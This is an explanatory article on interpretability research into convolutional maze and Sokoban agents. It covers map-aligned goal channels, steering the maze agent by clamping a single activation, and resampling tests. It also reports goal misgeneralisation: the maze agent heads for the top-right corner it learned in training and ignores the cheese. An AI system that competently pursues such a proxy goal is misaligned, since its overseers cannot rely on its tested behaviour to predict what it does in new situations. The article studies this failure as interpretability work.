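# Map-aligned goal codes in convolutional maze and Sokoban agents, and how far they can be edited

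## How a convolutional agent keeps a map of the board

Some neural networks that learn to play maze and board games develop internal grids of numbers that line up with the game board. A high number in such a grid marks a goal or a planned move at the matching spot on the board. Researchers can often redirect the agent by changing that number while the network is running, without retraining it. They have tried this on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze, on agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and on an agent that collects keys in the game Heist.

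Interest in these goal codes comes largely from the worry that a network can behave well in every test and then competently pursue a different goal in a new situation, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. The maze agent has this fault. During its training the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran it on mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese. If a goal is stored in a known place inside the network, researchers can inspect it directly instead of inferring it from behaviour, and a mark on a map is about the easiest kind of goal to inspect.

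### The agents and their training

Each of these agents is a policy, a function that takes the current view of the game and returns a probability for every available move. Reinforcement learning finds that function by trial and error. As the agent plays, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it computes) so that moves that led to reward become more likely. Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated mazes, giving a reward of +10 and ending the game when the agent reached the cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights, and at each step the agent can move in one of four directions or stand still.

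In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a Sokoban agent trained with rewards of +10 for finishing a level and +1 for putting a box on a target, and penalties of 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

The networks' convolutional structure strongly biases them towards representing the board as a map. None of these rewards depends on the representation, so training could in principle have produced any internal format that wins games.

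### Convolution

An activation is a number that a network computes inside itself while processing one input. In a convolutional layer the activations form grids. The layer has a small block of weights, called a kernel and often 3×3, which it lays over one patch of the input; it multiplies the numbers that overlap and adds up the products. The sum becomes one cell of the output. Then the kernel slides along by one cell and does the same again with the same weights. For a one-dimensional input x and a kernel with three weights a, b and c, the output at every position i is

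y_i = a·x_(i−1) + b·x_i + c·x_(i+1)

A layer runs many kernels side by side, and each one produces its own output grid. Such a grid is a channel.

Because a, b and c are the same at every i, a pattern that moves to a new place gets the same response in the new place. As a formula, f(shift x) = shift f(x): shifting the input and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then shifting the output. This property is translation equivariance. Invariance is something else, namely f(shift x) = f(x), where the output ignores the shift altogether. A program that only has to tell whether a photo contains a dog should end up invariant, since the dog's position doesn't matter. An agent that has to walk to the cheese can't afford that. (According to *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), signal-processing books routinely write "shift-invariance" when they mean equivariance, which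 is a good way to get confused.)

The converse also holds. As Jespersen (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, a local linear layer that commutes with every translation must be a convolution. A general linear layer computes y_i as the sum over j of W_ij·x_j, with a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions. If we ignore the edges of the grid and require that shifting the input by s also shifts the output by s, the weights on each x_j match for every input only if W_(i+s)(j+s) = W_ij. The weight therefore depends only on the offset between i and j, so the whole grid shares one kernel.

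Between convolutions, a network applies a simple non-linear function to each cell separately, which also preserves positions. If two layers each commute with shifts, so do the two applied in sequence. Depth alone therefore doesn't scramble the positions, and the top-left cell of a channel many layers in can still correspond to the top left of the board.

### Matching cells to squares

The maze agent plays on a 25×25 grid of squares, which its network sees as a 64×64 colour image, so each square is 64/25 = 2.56 pixels wide. Before the layer that Mini and colleagues studied, about halfway through the network, two pooling steps each halve the grid, from 64 to 32 and then to 16. Each cell in that layer is therefore 4 pixels wide, or 4/2.56 = 1.5625 squares. Mini and colleagues convert between cells and squares with a linear scaling. The tenth cell from the left, for instance, covers nearly all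 of the fifteenth column of squares and five-eighths of the sixteenth, so an edit to one cell targets a small patch of maze and can't always single out one square.

The grids inside the Sokoban agents need no scaling to match the board. Both agents are Deep Repeated ConvLSTMs (DRCs), recurrent convolutional networks that here run three rounds of computation through three layers for each move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) trains a version that sees an 8×8 board and uses 3×3 kernels with a ring of zeros around the input. The zeros give the kernel something to overlap at the edges, so the grid stays 8×8 throughout the network.

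| Agent | Input | Board | Grids at the layer studied | Squares per cell, along one side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 64×64 colour image | 25×25 | 128 channels of 16×16 (32,768 activations) | 1.56 |
| Sokoban, smaller board | 8×8 grid of symbols | 8×8 | 32 channels of 8×8 in each of 3 layers | 1 |
| Sokoban, larger board | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square | 10×10, outer ring always wall | 32 channels of 10×10 in each of 3 layers | 1 |

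Bush and colleagues tested whether cell (3, 5) carries information about square (3, 5), which equal sizes alone don't prove. They used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict a given quantity from a network's activations. Some probes used only the activations at the matching cell, while others used the 3×3 patch around it and had nine times as many weights. The larger probes performed only slightly better, so the information about a square is in the matching cell.

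In the larger-board agent, most channels are slightly misaligned with the board. Taufeeque and colleagues compared each channel with the board at a range of small offsets and picked the best fit. Of the 96 channels, 25 lined up exactly, 70 were offset by one square in at least one direction, and one was offset by two squares. This is compatible with equivariance because a kernel can shift everything by the same amount. The offsets may come from the 4×4 kernels at the network's input, since a kernel of even width has no middle cell and its output has to land slightly to one side. Anyone editing such a channel has to look up its offset first, or the edit will mark a neighbouring square.

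### What breaks the alignment

Real networks are only approximately equivariant, and pooling is the most familiar cause. If a row of six cells has a 1 in cell 3 and zeros elsewhere, and pooling keeps the larger number of each pair (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6), the output is 0, 1, 0. If the 1 moves to cell 4, the output doesn't change. If it moves to cell 5, the output becomes 0, 0, 1. Shifting the input by two cells shifts the output by one, but shifting it by one cell may not change the output at all. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gabot, Lim and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the step that discards cells, which always keeps the same positions whether or not the input has moved. Convolutions that slide by more than one cell have the same problem.

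After the maze agent's network halves the resolution twice, only shifts by a multiple of 4 pixels are preserved exactly. The cheese moves in squares of 2.56 pixels, and no move shorter than the full width of the maze is a multiple of 4 pixels. So the peak follows the cheese in uneven steps and sometimes stays in the same cell when the cheese moves one square.

The ring of zeros at the border does subtler damage, because it lets the network detect where the border is. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, put an identical image patch in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of a picture and trained a network with one layer and a single 5×5 kernel to tell which. A perfectly equivariant layer followed by a global maximum could do no better than chance. Their network was always right, because a kernel can learn to shift its response slightly to one side,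 so that it falls off the grid in one corner and stays on it in the other. In ResNet-18, a deeper network, the effect reached 128 pixels in from the edge. The Sokoban boards are so small that edge information can reach every square within a single move, and Taufeeque and colleagues' agent receives the edge directly, as an extra input channel with ones along the border. That agent also takes the average and maximum of its grids and feeds a mix of the two back to all squares in the next round, which spreads information quickly but discards its location.

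To produce move probabilities, all of these agents flatten their last grids into one long list and pass it to a dense layer, where each unit has a separate weight for every entry. Favoni (2025), in *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories*, writes that flattening "completely breaks the symmetry". In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, the list has 10×10×32 = 3,200 entries and feeds 256 units, which makes about 0.8 million weights tied to particular squares of a 10×10 board. The convolutional part has no weights tied to particular squares. In earlier work, the same group replaced the dense part with a 135-parameter probe, which picked the same move 77.9% of the time, and could then run the rest of the network on boards two to three times larger in area.

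The dense layer probably matters most for editing. The layers before it treat a peak in much the same way wherever it appears. The dense layer has separate weights for each location, so identical peaks in different places need not affect the agent equally.

### Topographic codes, and a corridor

A topographic code is a channel whose grid lines up with the board, so that the position of a peak shows which place on the board it represents. The maze agent's cheese channels, which peak where the cheese lies, are topographic codes. So are the path channels in Sokoban, which are active at the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a given direction. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent also has four channels, one per direction, that are active on all squares at once to indicate the next move. These have the right shape but are not topographic codes, because the position of the activity carries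 no information.

In a toy example, an agent stands in cell 4 of a seven-cell corridor, and the goal is in cell 6. One channel encodes the goal as a 1 at cell 6 and 0 elsewhere. Later layers spread that peak outwards, halving it with every step, and the agent moves to whichever neighbouring cell has the larger value. Convolution can do this spreading with two extra channels. In one, each cell repeatedly takes half the value of its left neighbour, and in the other, half the value of its right neighbour. Each round carries the signal one cell further.

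| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (agent) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak at cell 6 | 0.031 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Peak at cell 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

With the peak at cell 6, the agent compares 0.125 on its left with 0.5 on its right and goes right. Writing a 0 at cell 6 and a 1 at cell 1 moves the peak to cell 1. The agent then compares 0.25 on its left with 0.0625 on its right and goes left. This edit changes two numbers and leaves the weights alone, and making it requires knowing only which cell is which.

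Suppose the editor writes a 1 at cell 1 but leaves the 1 at cell 6. The contributions add to 0.375 on the left and 0.5625 on the right, so the agent still goes right. If the peak at cell 1 has height h, the agent goes left when 0.125 + 0.25h > 0.5 + 0.0625h, or h > 2. When the real goal's peak remains, an edit may need a higher peak than the network would normally produce, particularly if the real goal is closer to the agent.

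A network could instead store the same goals as arbitrary learned vectors, such as (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) for "goal in cell 6" and (−0.7, 0.1, 1.5) for "goal in cell 1". Knowing the vector for cell 6 would not help an editor work out the vector for cell 1. They would have to put a goal in cell 1, run the network and record the resulting vector, or train a probe on many such runs. If no goal ever appeared in cell 1 during training, there may be no usable vector, or later layers may not respond to it usefully.

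The map avoids most of this because the same weights process cell 1 and cell 6. Presumably that is also why the maze agent can mark cheese anywhere in the maze after training with cheese only in a 5×5 corner. Shared weights don't guarantee this, though, because the network ends in a dense layer.

### Four kinds of edit

Clamping means overwriting an activation with a fixed value and letting the rest of the computation run normally. Moving the peak in the corridor took two clamps. Mini and colleagues clamped one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5. Clamping doesn't require a second run of the network, but the editor must already have a hypothesis about what the activation represents.

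Resampling replaces some activations with the ones the same network produced on a different input. It needs less theory, and it keeps each activation within the range the network produces, although the combination may still be new to the network. It can also test whether a group of channels carries only the location of the cheese. If so, swapping in their values from another maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, however different the walls are. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were in that other place. Mini and colleagues ran both tests.

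Researchers test whether a component matters by ablation, which means replacing its contribution with zero or its average and seeing what gets worse. The DRC carries two sets of grids from one round to the next, the cell state and the hidden state. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the cell state to its average at the start of every move, performance fell by about 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent could not solve any levels. The average is often a fairer choice than zero, because a channel may never be near zero in normal play, and setting it to zero can disrupt the agent for reasons unrelated to the information the channel holds.

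The remaining method adds or subtracts a difference vector, which is the activations on one input minus those on a matched input. If a is the activations in the current run, the edited activations are

a′ = a + α·(a_with − a_without)

where a_with and a_without might come from the same maze with and without cheese, and α sets the strength and the sign. In the corridor, the difference between "goal in cell 6" and "no goal" is a single 1 at cell 6. Subtracting it (α = −1) wipes out a goal in cell 6. Subtracting it when the goal is in cell 1 leaves that goal untouched and digs a hole of −1 at cell 6, and the agent goes left as before. So with a topographic code, a vector that looks like "wanting the goal" may really be "goal at this place". One can check by trying it on a board where the goal has moved.

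### Reading a code and writing to it

We read a code when a probe predicts the agent's next moves from its activations, and we write to it when an edit changes those moves. Success at reading doesn't guarantee success at writing. Suppose the corridor network has two channels, A and B, that always hold the same value, and later layers use only A. Because the channels match, a probe with weights of 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B can read the goal perfectly. But the smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds about 1.1 to B and only 0.12 to A. The probe's output then corresponds to a new goal, while the agent's behavior hardly changes.

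Taufeeque and colleagues think something like this happened with earlier probes on the Sokoban network, which put weight on the path channels and also on channels that merely correlate with them. They measured how often an edit made the agent take a different move chosen by the experimenter. Writing through a probe for the agent's own movements worked 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for writing directly to the matching channels. For box movements, the probe did nearly as well as the channels. The gap between reading and writing can therefore be wide or negligible within one network, and the only way to measure it is to make the edit.

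## The channels that mark the cheese in the maze agent

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built the maze agent to demonstrate the failure named in their paper's title, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They started from Maze, a game in Procgen, a benchmark of simple video games that generates a new level for each seed number. The mazes have no loops or islands, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. They range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, with walls filling the rest of the grid around the smaller ones, and the mouse always starts at the bottom left. The original game puts the cheese at a random place, but Langosco and colleagues fixed it in the top-right corner for training and put it back at random places for testing. In these tests, the trained agent ignored the cheese and went to the empty corner.

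Low reward in a new environment isn't enough to diagnose goal misgeneralisation, since an agent that moves at random also gets low reward. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition therefore also compares two probabilities of the agent's path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over agents that each pursue some goal. The second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over "devices", which are fixed rules that turn an observation into a move. The agent has misgeneralised if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ).

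Langosco and colleagues calculated how likely artificial paths on a 20×20 grid were under the goal-directed and device explanations. For a path to the goal's former location, −log p was 14.1 under the goal-directed explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more likely). For a policy that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting square, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device explanation fit slightly better. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the diagnosis for the maze network relies on observing its behavior.

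If the cheese is always on the same square, the agent can reach it without learning what cheese looks like. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained 15 networks, with the cheese for network n placed on a random free square among the top-right n×n squares. Networks trained with larger regions more often found cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network with n = 5. In its training mazes the cheese was near the corner but usually not on the corner square, so heading for the corner and then looking around for cheese would have worked nearly every time. The networks with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region.

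There is a more general argument for why training can produce this result. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce the agent's reward. If a share α of the training levels are distinguishing and the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that only gets within ε of the best possible score can therefore produce that agent whenever α ≤ ε. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels led to misgeneralisation. Methods that keep picking the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust, though they didn't always prevent the problem. It is harder to predict from an agent's training history which goal it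 will pursue, a question that *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies using more than 100 training sequences.

### The network

The maze network has 15 convolutional layers, in three blocks of five. Each block starts with a convolution and a pooling step that halves the grid, followed by two residual blocks. A residual block applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and then a convolution, repeats both steps, and adds the result to its input. After the third block, dense layers output the move probabilities and a separate estimate of future reward. The network has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image.

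Mini and colleagues looked at the activations after the first residual block of the second block, which is after the eighth convolution. At that depth, a pixel in the middle of the image can affect about 100 of the 256 cells in a channel, and a pixel in the corner can affect only 25. A cell can therefore reflect the cheese and the walls around it, but not the whole maze.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

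The agent with n = 5 goes to the cheese in some mazes, to the top-right corner in others, and to neither in a few. To find out whether this was predictable, Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square, which is the square where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split, because the agent has nothing to choose if the cheese is on the way to the corner. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, since those resemble the training mazes. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes, which is therefore the accuracy of always predicting "cheese". This is a much milder failure than that of the agent whose cheese never moved.

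They then tried to do better with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a maze and converts the sum into a probability. Of the 11 candidate features, ten were distances between landmarks (the cheese, the decision square, the corner square and the corner region), measured either in a straight line or in steps along the maze. The other was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left of the grid. Six features beat the baseline when used alone. The best, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner region, reached 77.5%. The distance from the decision square to the corner didn't help.

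The six useful features overlap a lot. For example, the straight-line distance and the step distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886 in these mazes. When two features are nearly the same, a regression can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one, and then neither sign means much. Mini and colleagues therefore refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and looked for features whose weights never changed sign. They found three, which alone gave 82.4% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for all six. These three features remove a bit more than a third of the baseline's errors. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable because the agent samples its moves from its action probabilities.

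| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner square | 75.9% |
| Without the steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The fitted formula is

log-odds of reaching the cheese = 1.355 − 1.405·C − 0.577·S − 0.516·E

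where C is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square, S the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and E the straight-line distance between those same two squares. The weights are too large for distances counted in squares, so the distances are presumably rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On that reading, the agent reaches the cheese with probability 79% in a maze where all three are average. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner, with the other two held fixed, lowers this to 49%. Mini and colleagues warn against leaning on the sizes of the weights, and put their trust in the signs.

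The role of E is surprising, because the mouse can't walk through walls and an agent that maximised its training reward would have no use for it. S would also have little effect on such an agent. The discount factor in training was 0.999 per step, so cheese is worth 9.80 at 20 steps away and 9.61 at 40, while going to the empty corner is worth nothing. Mini and colleagues conclude that the cheese attracts the agent more when it is visually close, even though the network receives the whole maze at every step.

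The evidence for E is weaker than for C and S. Dropping E lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 7 of the 1,048 mazes in a validation set, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs dropping it did not lower accuracy. Mini and colleagues fitted the same regression to the networks with n = 3 to n = 15, using about 550 mazes for each. C and S had negative weights in all 13 networks, while the weight of E was negative in nine, exactly zero in three and positive in one. They also tested S directly by editing a maze to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the agent became far less likely to go for the cheese.

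Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals, with the maze determining which one it pursues. The regression results fit that description, but they would also fit an agent with one fixed trade-off, such as a small value for being near the corner at each step and a bonus for the cheese. The two are hard to tell apart using statistics about a single choice per maze.

### Eleven channels out of 128

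The behaviour suggests that the network computes where the cheese is and uses that location more in some mazes than in others. To find where the network represents it, the researchers compared activations on the same maze with and without cheese, then looked through the channels that differed. Channel 55 stood out because its value is about +0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere. When they moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. Setting the whole channel to zero slightly but reliably weakened the agent's tendency to go to the cheese, and seemed to change nothing else.

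The negative values probably matter less than the positive ones. The next residual block begins with a ReLU, which turns every −0.2 into 0, so its convolutions receive a grid that is zero except near the cheese. But the block also adds its unmodified input to its output, so the negative values still reach the third block.

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around, watched all 128 channels, and found 11 that tracked it: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They judged this by eye, without a numerical criterion, so a channel that holds the cheese's position faintly, or mixed up with the walls, would be easy to miss. They conclude that the representation of the goal is redundant, and the small effect of deleting channel 55 supports that.

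For a rough comparison, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a maze agent that multiplies pairs of convolution outputs where a standard network would apply a ReLU. They trained linear probes to tell 2,000 mazes with cheese at position (8, 14) from 2,000 mazes without cheese. Probes on the outputs of the residual blocks had F1 scores (a measure that penalises both missed cheese and false alarms) of 99.88% or 100%. So did a probe on the first convolution, unsurprisingly, since the cheese is visible in the image.

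Oozeer and colleagues then split a probe's weights into independent directions, each a weighted mixture of channels. The strongest direction accounted for 30% of the variance, and it took 16 directions to reach 90%. That network, too, therefore spreads information about a single cheese position over many channels. As with the Sokoban probes, the agent may not use the information a probe decodes, so the count of 16 is only weak evidence of how many channels the agent relies on.

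Because the cheese's location is so easy to read, a channel that is active there proves little by itself. The important questions are whether the rest of the network uses these 11 channels to find the cheese and whether it uses them for anything else.

### Swapping in another maze's activations

To test this, Mini and colleagues resampled the 11 channels from other mazes, using a method called causal scrubbing. They hypothesized that the 11 channels depend only on where the cheese is in the image, and that the other 117 can depend on anything.

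1. Put the mouse on the decision square of a maze, run the network and note the likeliest move.
2. Generate a donor maze with different walls. Its cheese is either at the same place in the image or somewhere else.
3. Run the network on the donor maze and save the activations of the 11 channels, which is 11 × 256 = 2,816 numbers.
4. Run the original maze again. At the layer in question, overwrite those 2,816 numbers with the saved ones and leave the remaining 29,952 as they are.
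5. Let the network finish and check whether the likeliest move has changed.

Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely move changed 40% of the time when the donor's cheese was in a different place and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

The 40% shows that the agent uses the cheese location in these channels. The likeliest move can easily stay the same even though the donor cheese was always in the wrong place, because the old and new cheese may lie down the same branch or the agent may have been heading for the corner anyway. The other 117 channels also still come from the original maze and may contain traces of the real cheese.

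The individual mazes that Mini and colleagues show are consistent with this. When the donor's cheese was near the top-right corner, the agent went to that spot in the original maze, although there was no cheese there. When the donor's cheese was far from the corner, the agent usually ignored the spot and went to the corner. The agent treats the donor's cheese location much like real cheese, which it also tends to ignore when it is far from the corner. So these channels seem to encode a location, while the decision whether to go there depends on computation elsewhere, at least some of it in later layers.

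If the 11 channels depended only on the cheese's position, replacing their activations with those from another maze with cheese in the same place would leave every move unchanged. A move changed in 22 mazes (11%), which rules out this strictest version of the hypothesis. Mini and colleagues accept this and say that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than the cheese.

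### A less flattering measure

The appendix of the same paper reports another measure. For each of the first 30 maze seeds, Mini and colleagues calculated the move probabilities at every free square before and after the swap, and averaged the absolute change. They used donors with the cheese in the same place and donors with the cheese at a random place. As a control, they did the same with 11 channels chosen at random from the remaining 117.

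| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese at a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

For the random channels in the bottom row, the donor's cheese location makes almost no difference, as one would expect from channels unrelated to cheese. The 0.06-point gap is in the wrong direction, which gives some idea of the noise. For the cheese channels, the gap is 0.38 points in the expected direction, so they respond to the cheese's location in a way that random channels don't.

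If the 11 cheese channels carried only the location of the cheese, replacing them would cause no disturbance when the cheese hasn't moved. By this measure, the disturbance is still 0.88, which is 70% of the 1.26 found when the cheese's location can vary. It is also larger than the disturbance from replacing random channels.

One of two explanations Mini and colleagues offer is that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects on the agent's moves, so replacing them, with matching cheese or not, would change more than replacing typical channels. A comparison with a single control channel gives this some support. Replacing channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with matching cheese and 0.31% otherwise, while replacing channel 52, which they chose at random, changed them by 0.06% in both cases. Even if this explanation is right, it only accounts for the cheese channels doing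 worse than random ones, and doesn't explain why matching the cheese leaves any effect at all.

They also point out that the average covers every free square, and at most squares in a corridor the agent has only one sensible way to go. In a maze with 300 free squares, completely reversing only the choice at the decision square would change the average by about 0.3 percentage points. Tiny, harmless shifts at every square could produce the same change. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent ends up at the cheese, and the 40% against 11% at the decision squares is better evidence. But the decision-square test has no control with random channels, so it doesn't show how much of the 11% would happen with any 11 channels.

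The tests support a weaker claim than the one Mini and colleagues set out to test. The 11 channels carry the location of the cheese and the agent acts on it, but they also carry something unidentified that affects its moves. The walls near each cell are an obvious candidate, since a cell at this depth depends on a sizeable neighbourhood of the image and the donor maze has different walls. The swap can't settle this because it replaces everything in the 11 channels at once, including the cheese's location, while clamping one cell of channel 55 changes much less.

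## Redirecting the maze agent by changing one activation

The swap between mazes overwrote 2,816 activations at a time. Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by overwriting a single one with a number they had picked themselves. The edit is a clamp on channel 55:

1. Choose a target square and find its position on the full 25×25 grid, counting the filler walls around smaller mazes.
2. Convert the position to a cell of the 16×16 grid by multiplying by 16/25 = 0.64. A square in the eighteenth column and the sixth row has its centre at 17.5 and 5.5, which becomes 11.2 and 3.52, so the cell is in the twelfth column and the fourth row.
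3. Run the network on the current image up to the layer in question and set that cell of channel 55 to +5.5.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and sample a move from the resulting probabilities.
5. Do the same at every step, because the network computes channel 55 afresh from each image.

In the successful examples, the mouse walks to the marked place and ignores the real cheese, although nothing in the image marks that place.

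A cell is wider than a square, but this reduces precision only slightly. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up study of the same network, points out that if we count rows and columns from 0, the maze generator always makes squares with two even coordinates open and squares with two odd coordinates walls. Parallel corridors are therefore at least two squares (1.28 cells) apart and never share a cell. Two open squares that share a cell are at most two steps apart along the maze.

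### Variants of the edit

Mini and colleagues chose 5.5 after trying a range of strengths on one maze, seed 0. They also tried spreading the edit over several of the channels that track the cheese, with a smaller value in each.

| Edit | Activations overwritten | Value at the target cell | Multiple of channel 55's usual peak (0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channel 55 | 1 | +5.5 | 9.2 |
| Channels 8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113 | 7 | +2.3 | 3.8 |
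| All eleven cheese channels | 11 | +1.0 | 1.7 |
| Channel 55, with −0.2 in every other cell | 256 | +5.6 | 9.3 |

The last edit replaces all of channel 55 with an artificial grid. It redirected the mouse about as well as the single clamp, so the agent doesn't seem to need the rest of the channel's usual pattern. The main side effect was that the real cheese became slightly less attractive. This is expected because the artificial grid erases the real cheese's mark in channel 55, while the single clamp leaves that mark to compete with the new peak, as in the corridor.

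Clamping a cell in channel 88 had much the same effect as clamping one in channel 55, but clamping a cell in channel 42 steered the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues say they don't know how to use channel 42 reliably.

### Scoring a redirection

To compare edits, Mini and colleagues needed a number for how strongly the agent tends towards a given square. If the direct route from the start to that square takes t steps, and p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities the agent gives to the correct move at each step, the normalised path probability is

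P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct route to a square. Suppose a square is four steps away and the agent makes the correct moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The product is 0.146, so the agent completes the direct route about 15% of the time. The score is the fourth root of 0.146, or 0.62.

Taking the root makes near and far squares comparable. An agent that moves correctly with probability 0.9 at every step scores 0.9 for a square 5 steps away and for one 50 steps away, although it completes the first route 59% of the time and the second 0.5% of the time. However, one bad step barely lowers the score of a long route. With 19 steps at 0.95 and one turn at 0.05, the score is 0.82, but the agent completes the route less than 2% of the time. The score can also be too low. An agent that stands still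 half the time and otherwise always moves correctly scores only 0.5, even though it always arrives.

The score also doesn't distinguish passing through a square from stopping there. An agent heading to the top-right corner scores highly for every square on its path, with or without an edit, so we need the unedited agent's scores for comparison.

### What the edits achieved

In each of the first 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted every open square and computed its score. Removing the cheese reduces the noise, but the scores then don't show whether the edit can outcompete real cheese.

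On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all open squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These scores are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If every step of a 12-step route had the average probability, the mouse would complete the route 0.5% of the time with channel 55 edited and 1.3% with all eleven edited. The real rates are probably higher, because the average mixes squares that are easy to reach with squares that are nearly impossible.

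Mini and colleagues don't give the corresponding average for the unedited agent. They show its scores as a heatmap, which is already dark along the route from the bottom left to the top right. They also plot the ratio of edited to unedited scores for the seven-channel edit. The ratio is above 1 at every distance from that route and peaks at about 5 for targets close to it. The edit raises the scores, but we can't tell how much of the 0.647 the agent would have scored without it.

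When Mini and colleagues put real cheese on the target square and left the network alone, the scores were higher than with any of the edits, including the eleven-channel one. They conclude that the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Real cheese produces a patch of activity in each channel, and its shape and size may vary between channels, whereas the edit writes the same number into one cell of each. The edit could therefore score lower even if the network had no other cheese channels.

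### Where the edit fails

The seven-channel edit works much better when the target is near the route to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues averaged its scores at each distance from that route, measured in steps. The average was about 0.9 on the route, fell below 0.3 by 25 steps, and levelled off at around 0.2 for distances up to 50.

On a long route, a score that low requires more than one unlikely step. If a 45-step route has one step with probability 0.01, at the junction, and 44 with probability 0.9, its score is still 0.81. For the score to fall to 0.3, the agent must be unlikely to follow the route at most of the squares along the side branch. So if the edited agent were placed halfway down the branch, it would probably turn around.

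The edit fails in some mazes. Mini and colleagues posted results for three randomly generated mazes without selecting them for impressiveness, and in one of these, seed 45,874, the mouse was hard to redirect at all. Later measurements over 100 mazes showed that scores fall as mazes get larger, for all three sets of channels, although another of the three mazes, seed 72,660, was larger and seemed easier to redirect, which had suggested the opposite. When Mini and colleagues reused the successful clamps from their main examples in other mazes of the same size, the most probable path didn't change in some of them, and in others the mouse went to the top-right corner.

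A commenter asked how often one could send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of the largest mazes. Mini and colleagues guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, with about 11 activations edited, but said they hadn't run the statistics. If the guess is roughly right, the difference is odd, because the two corners are mirror images across the route from start to finish and the maze generator doesn't favour either one.

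The unedited agent often fails to reach real cheese in the same places. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found that when the cheese was in the bottom-right corner, the agent reached it in only 40% of 1,000 15×15 mazes and almost never in 25×25 mazes. An edit that imitates cheese in that corner is unlikely to do better.

The same study found a partial explanation in the last convolutional layer, just before the network flattens its grids, where the total activity of some channels favours a particular direction. A high total in channel 121 favours going up, and one in channel 73 favours going right. In 25×25 mazes where channel 73's total was above 30 at the decision square, the mouse went right 98% of the time. When the cheese was in the training region, this always led towards the cheese. When it was elsewhere, the mouse went right towards the cheese in 33% of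 all the mazes and right towards the corner in 65%. Setting channel 121 to zero raised the success rate with cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%, so these totals do affect where the mouse goes.

This suggests that the edit pushes the agent toward the target without removing its existing push toward the corner. When the target is near the route to the corner, the two mostly point the same way, and a small extra push at a junction is enough. They conflict at every step if the target is far down a side branch.

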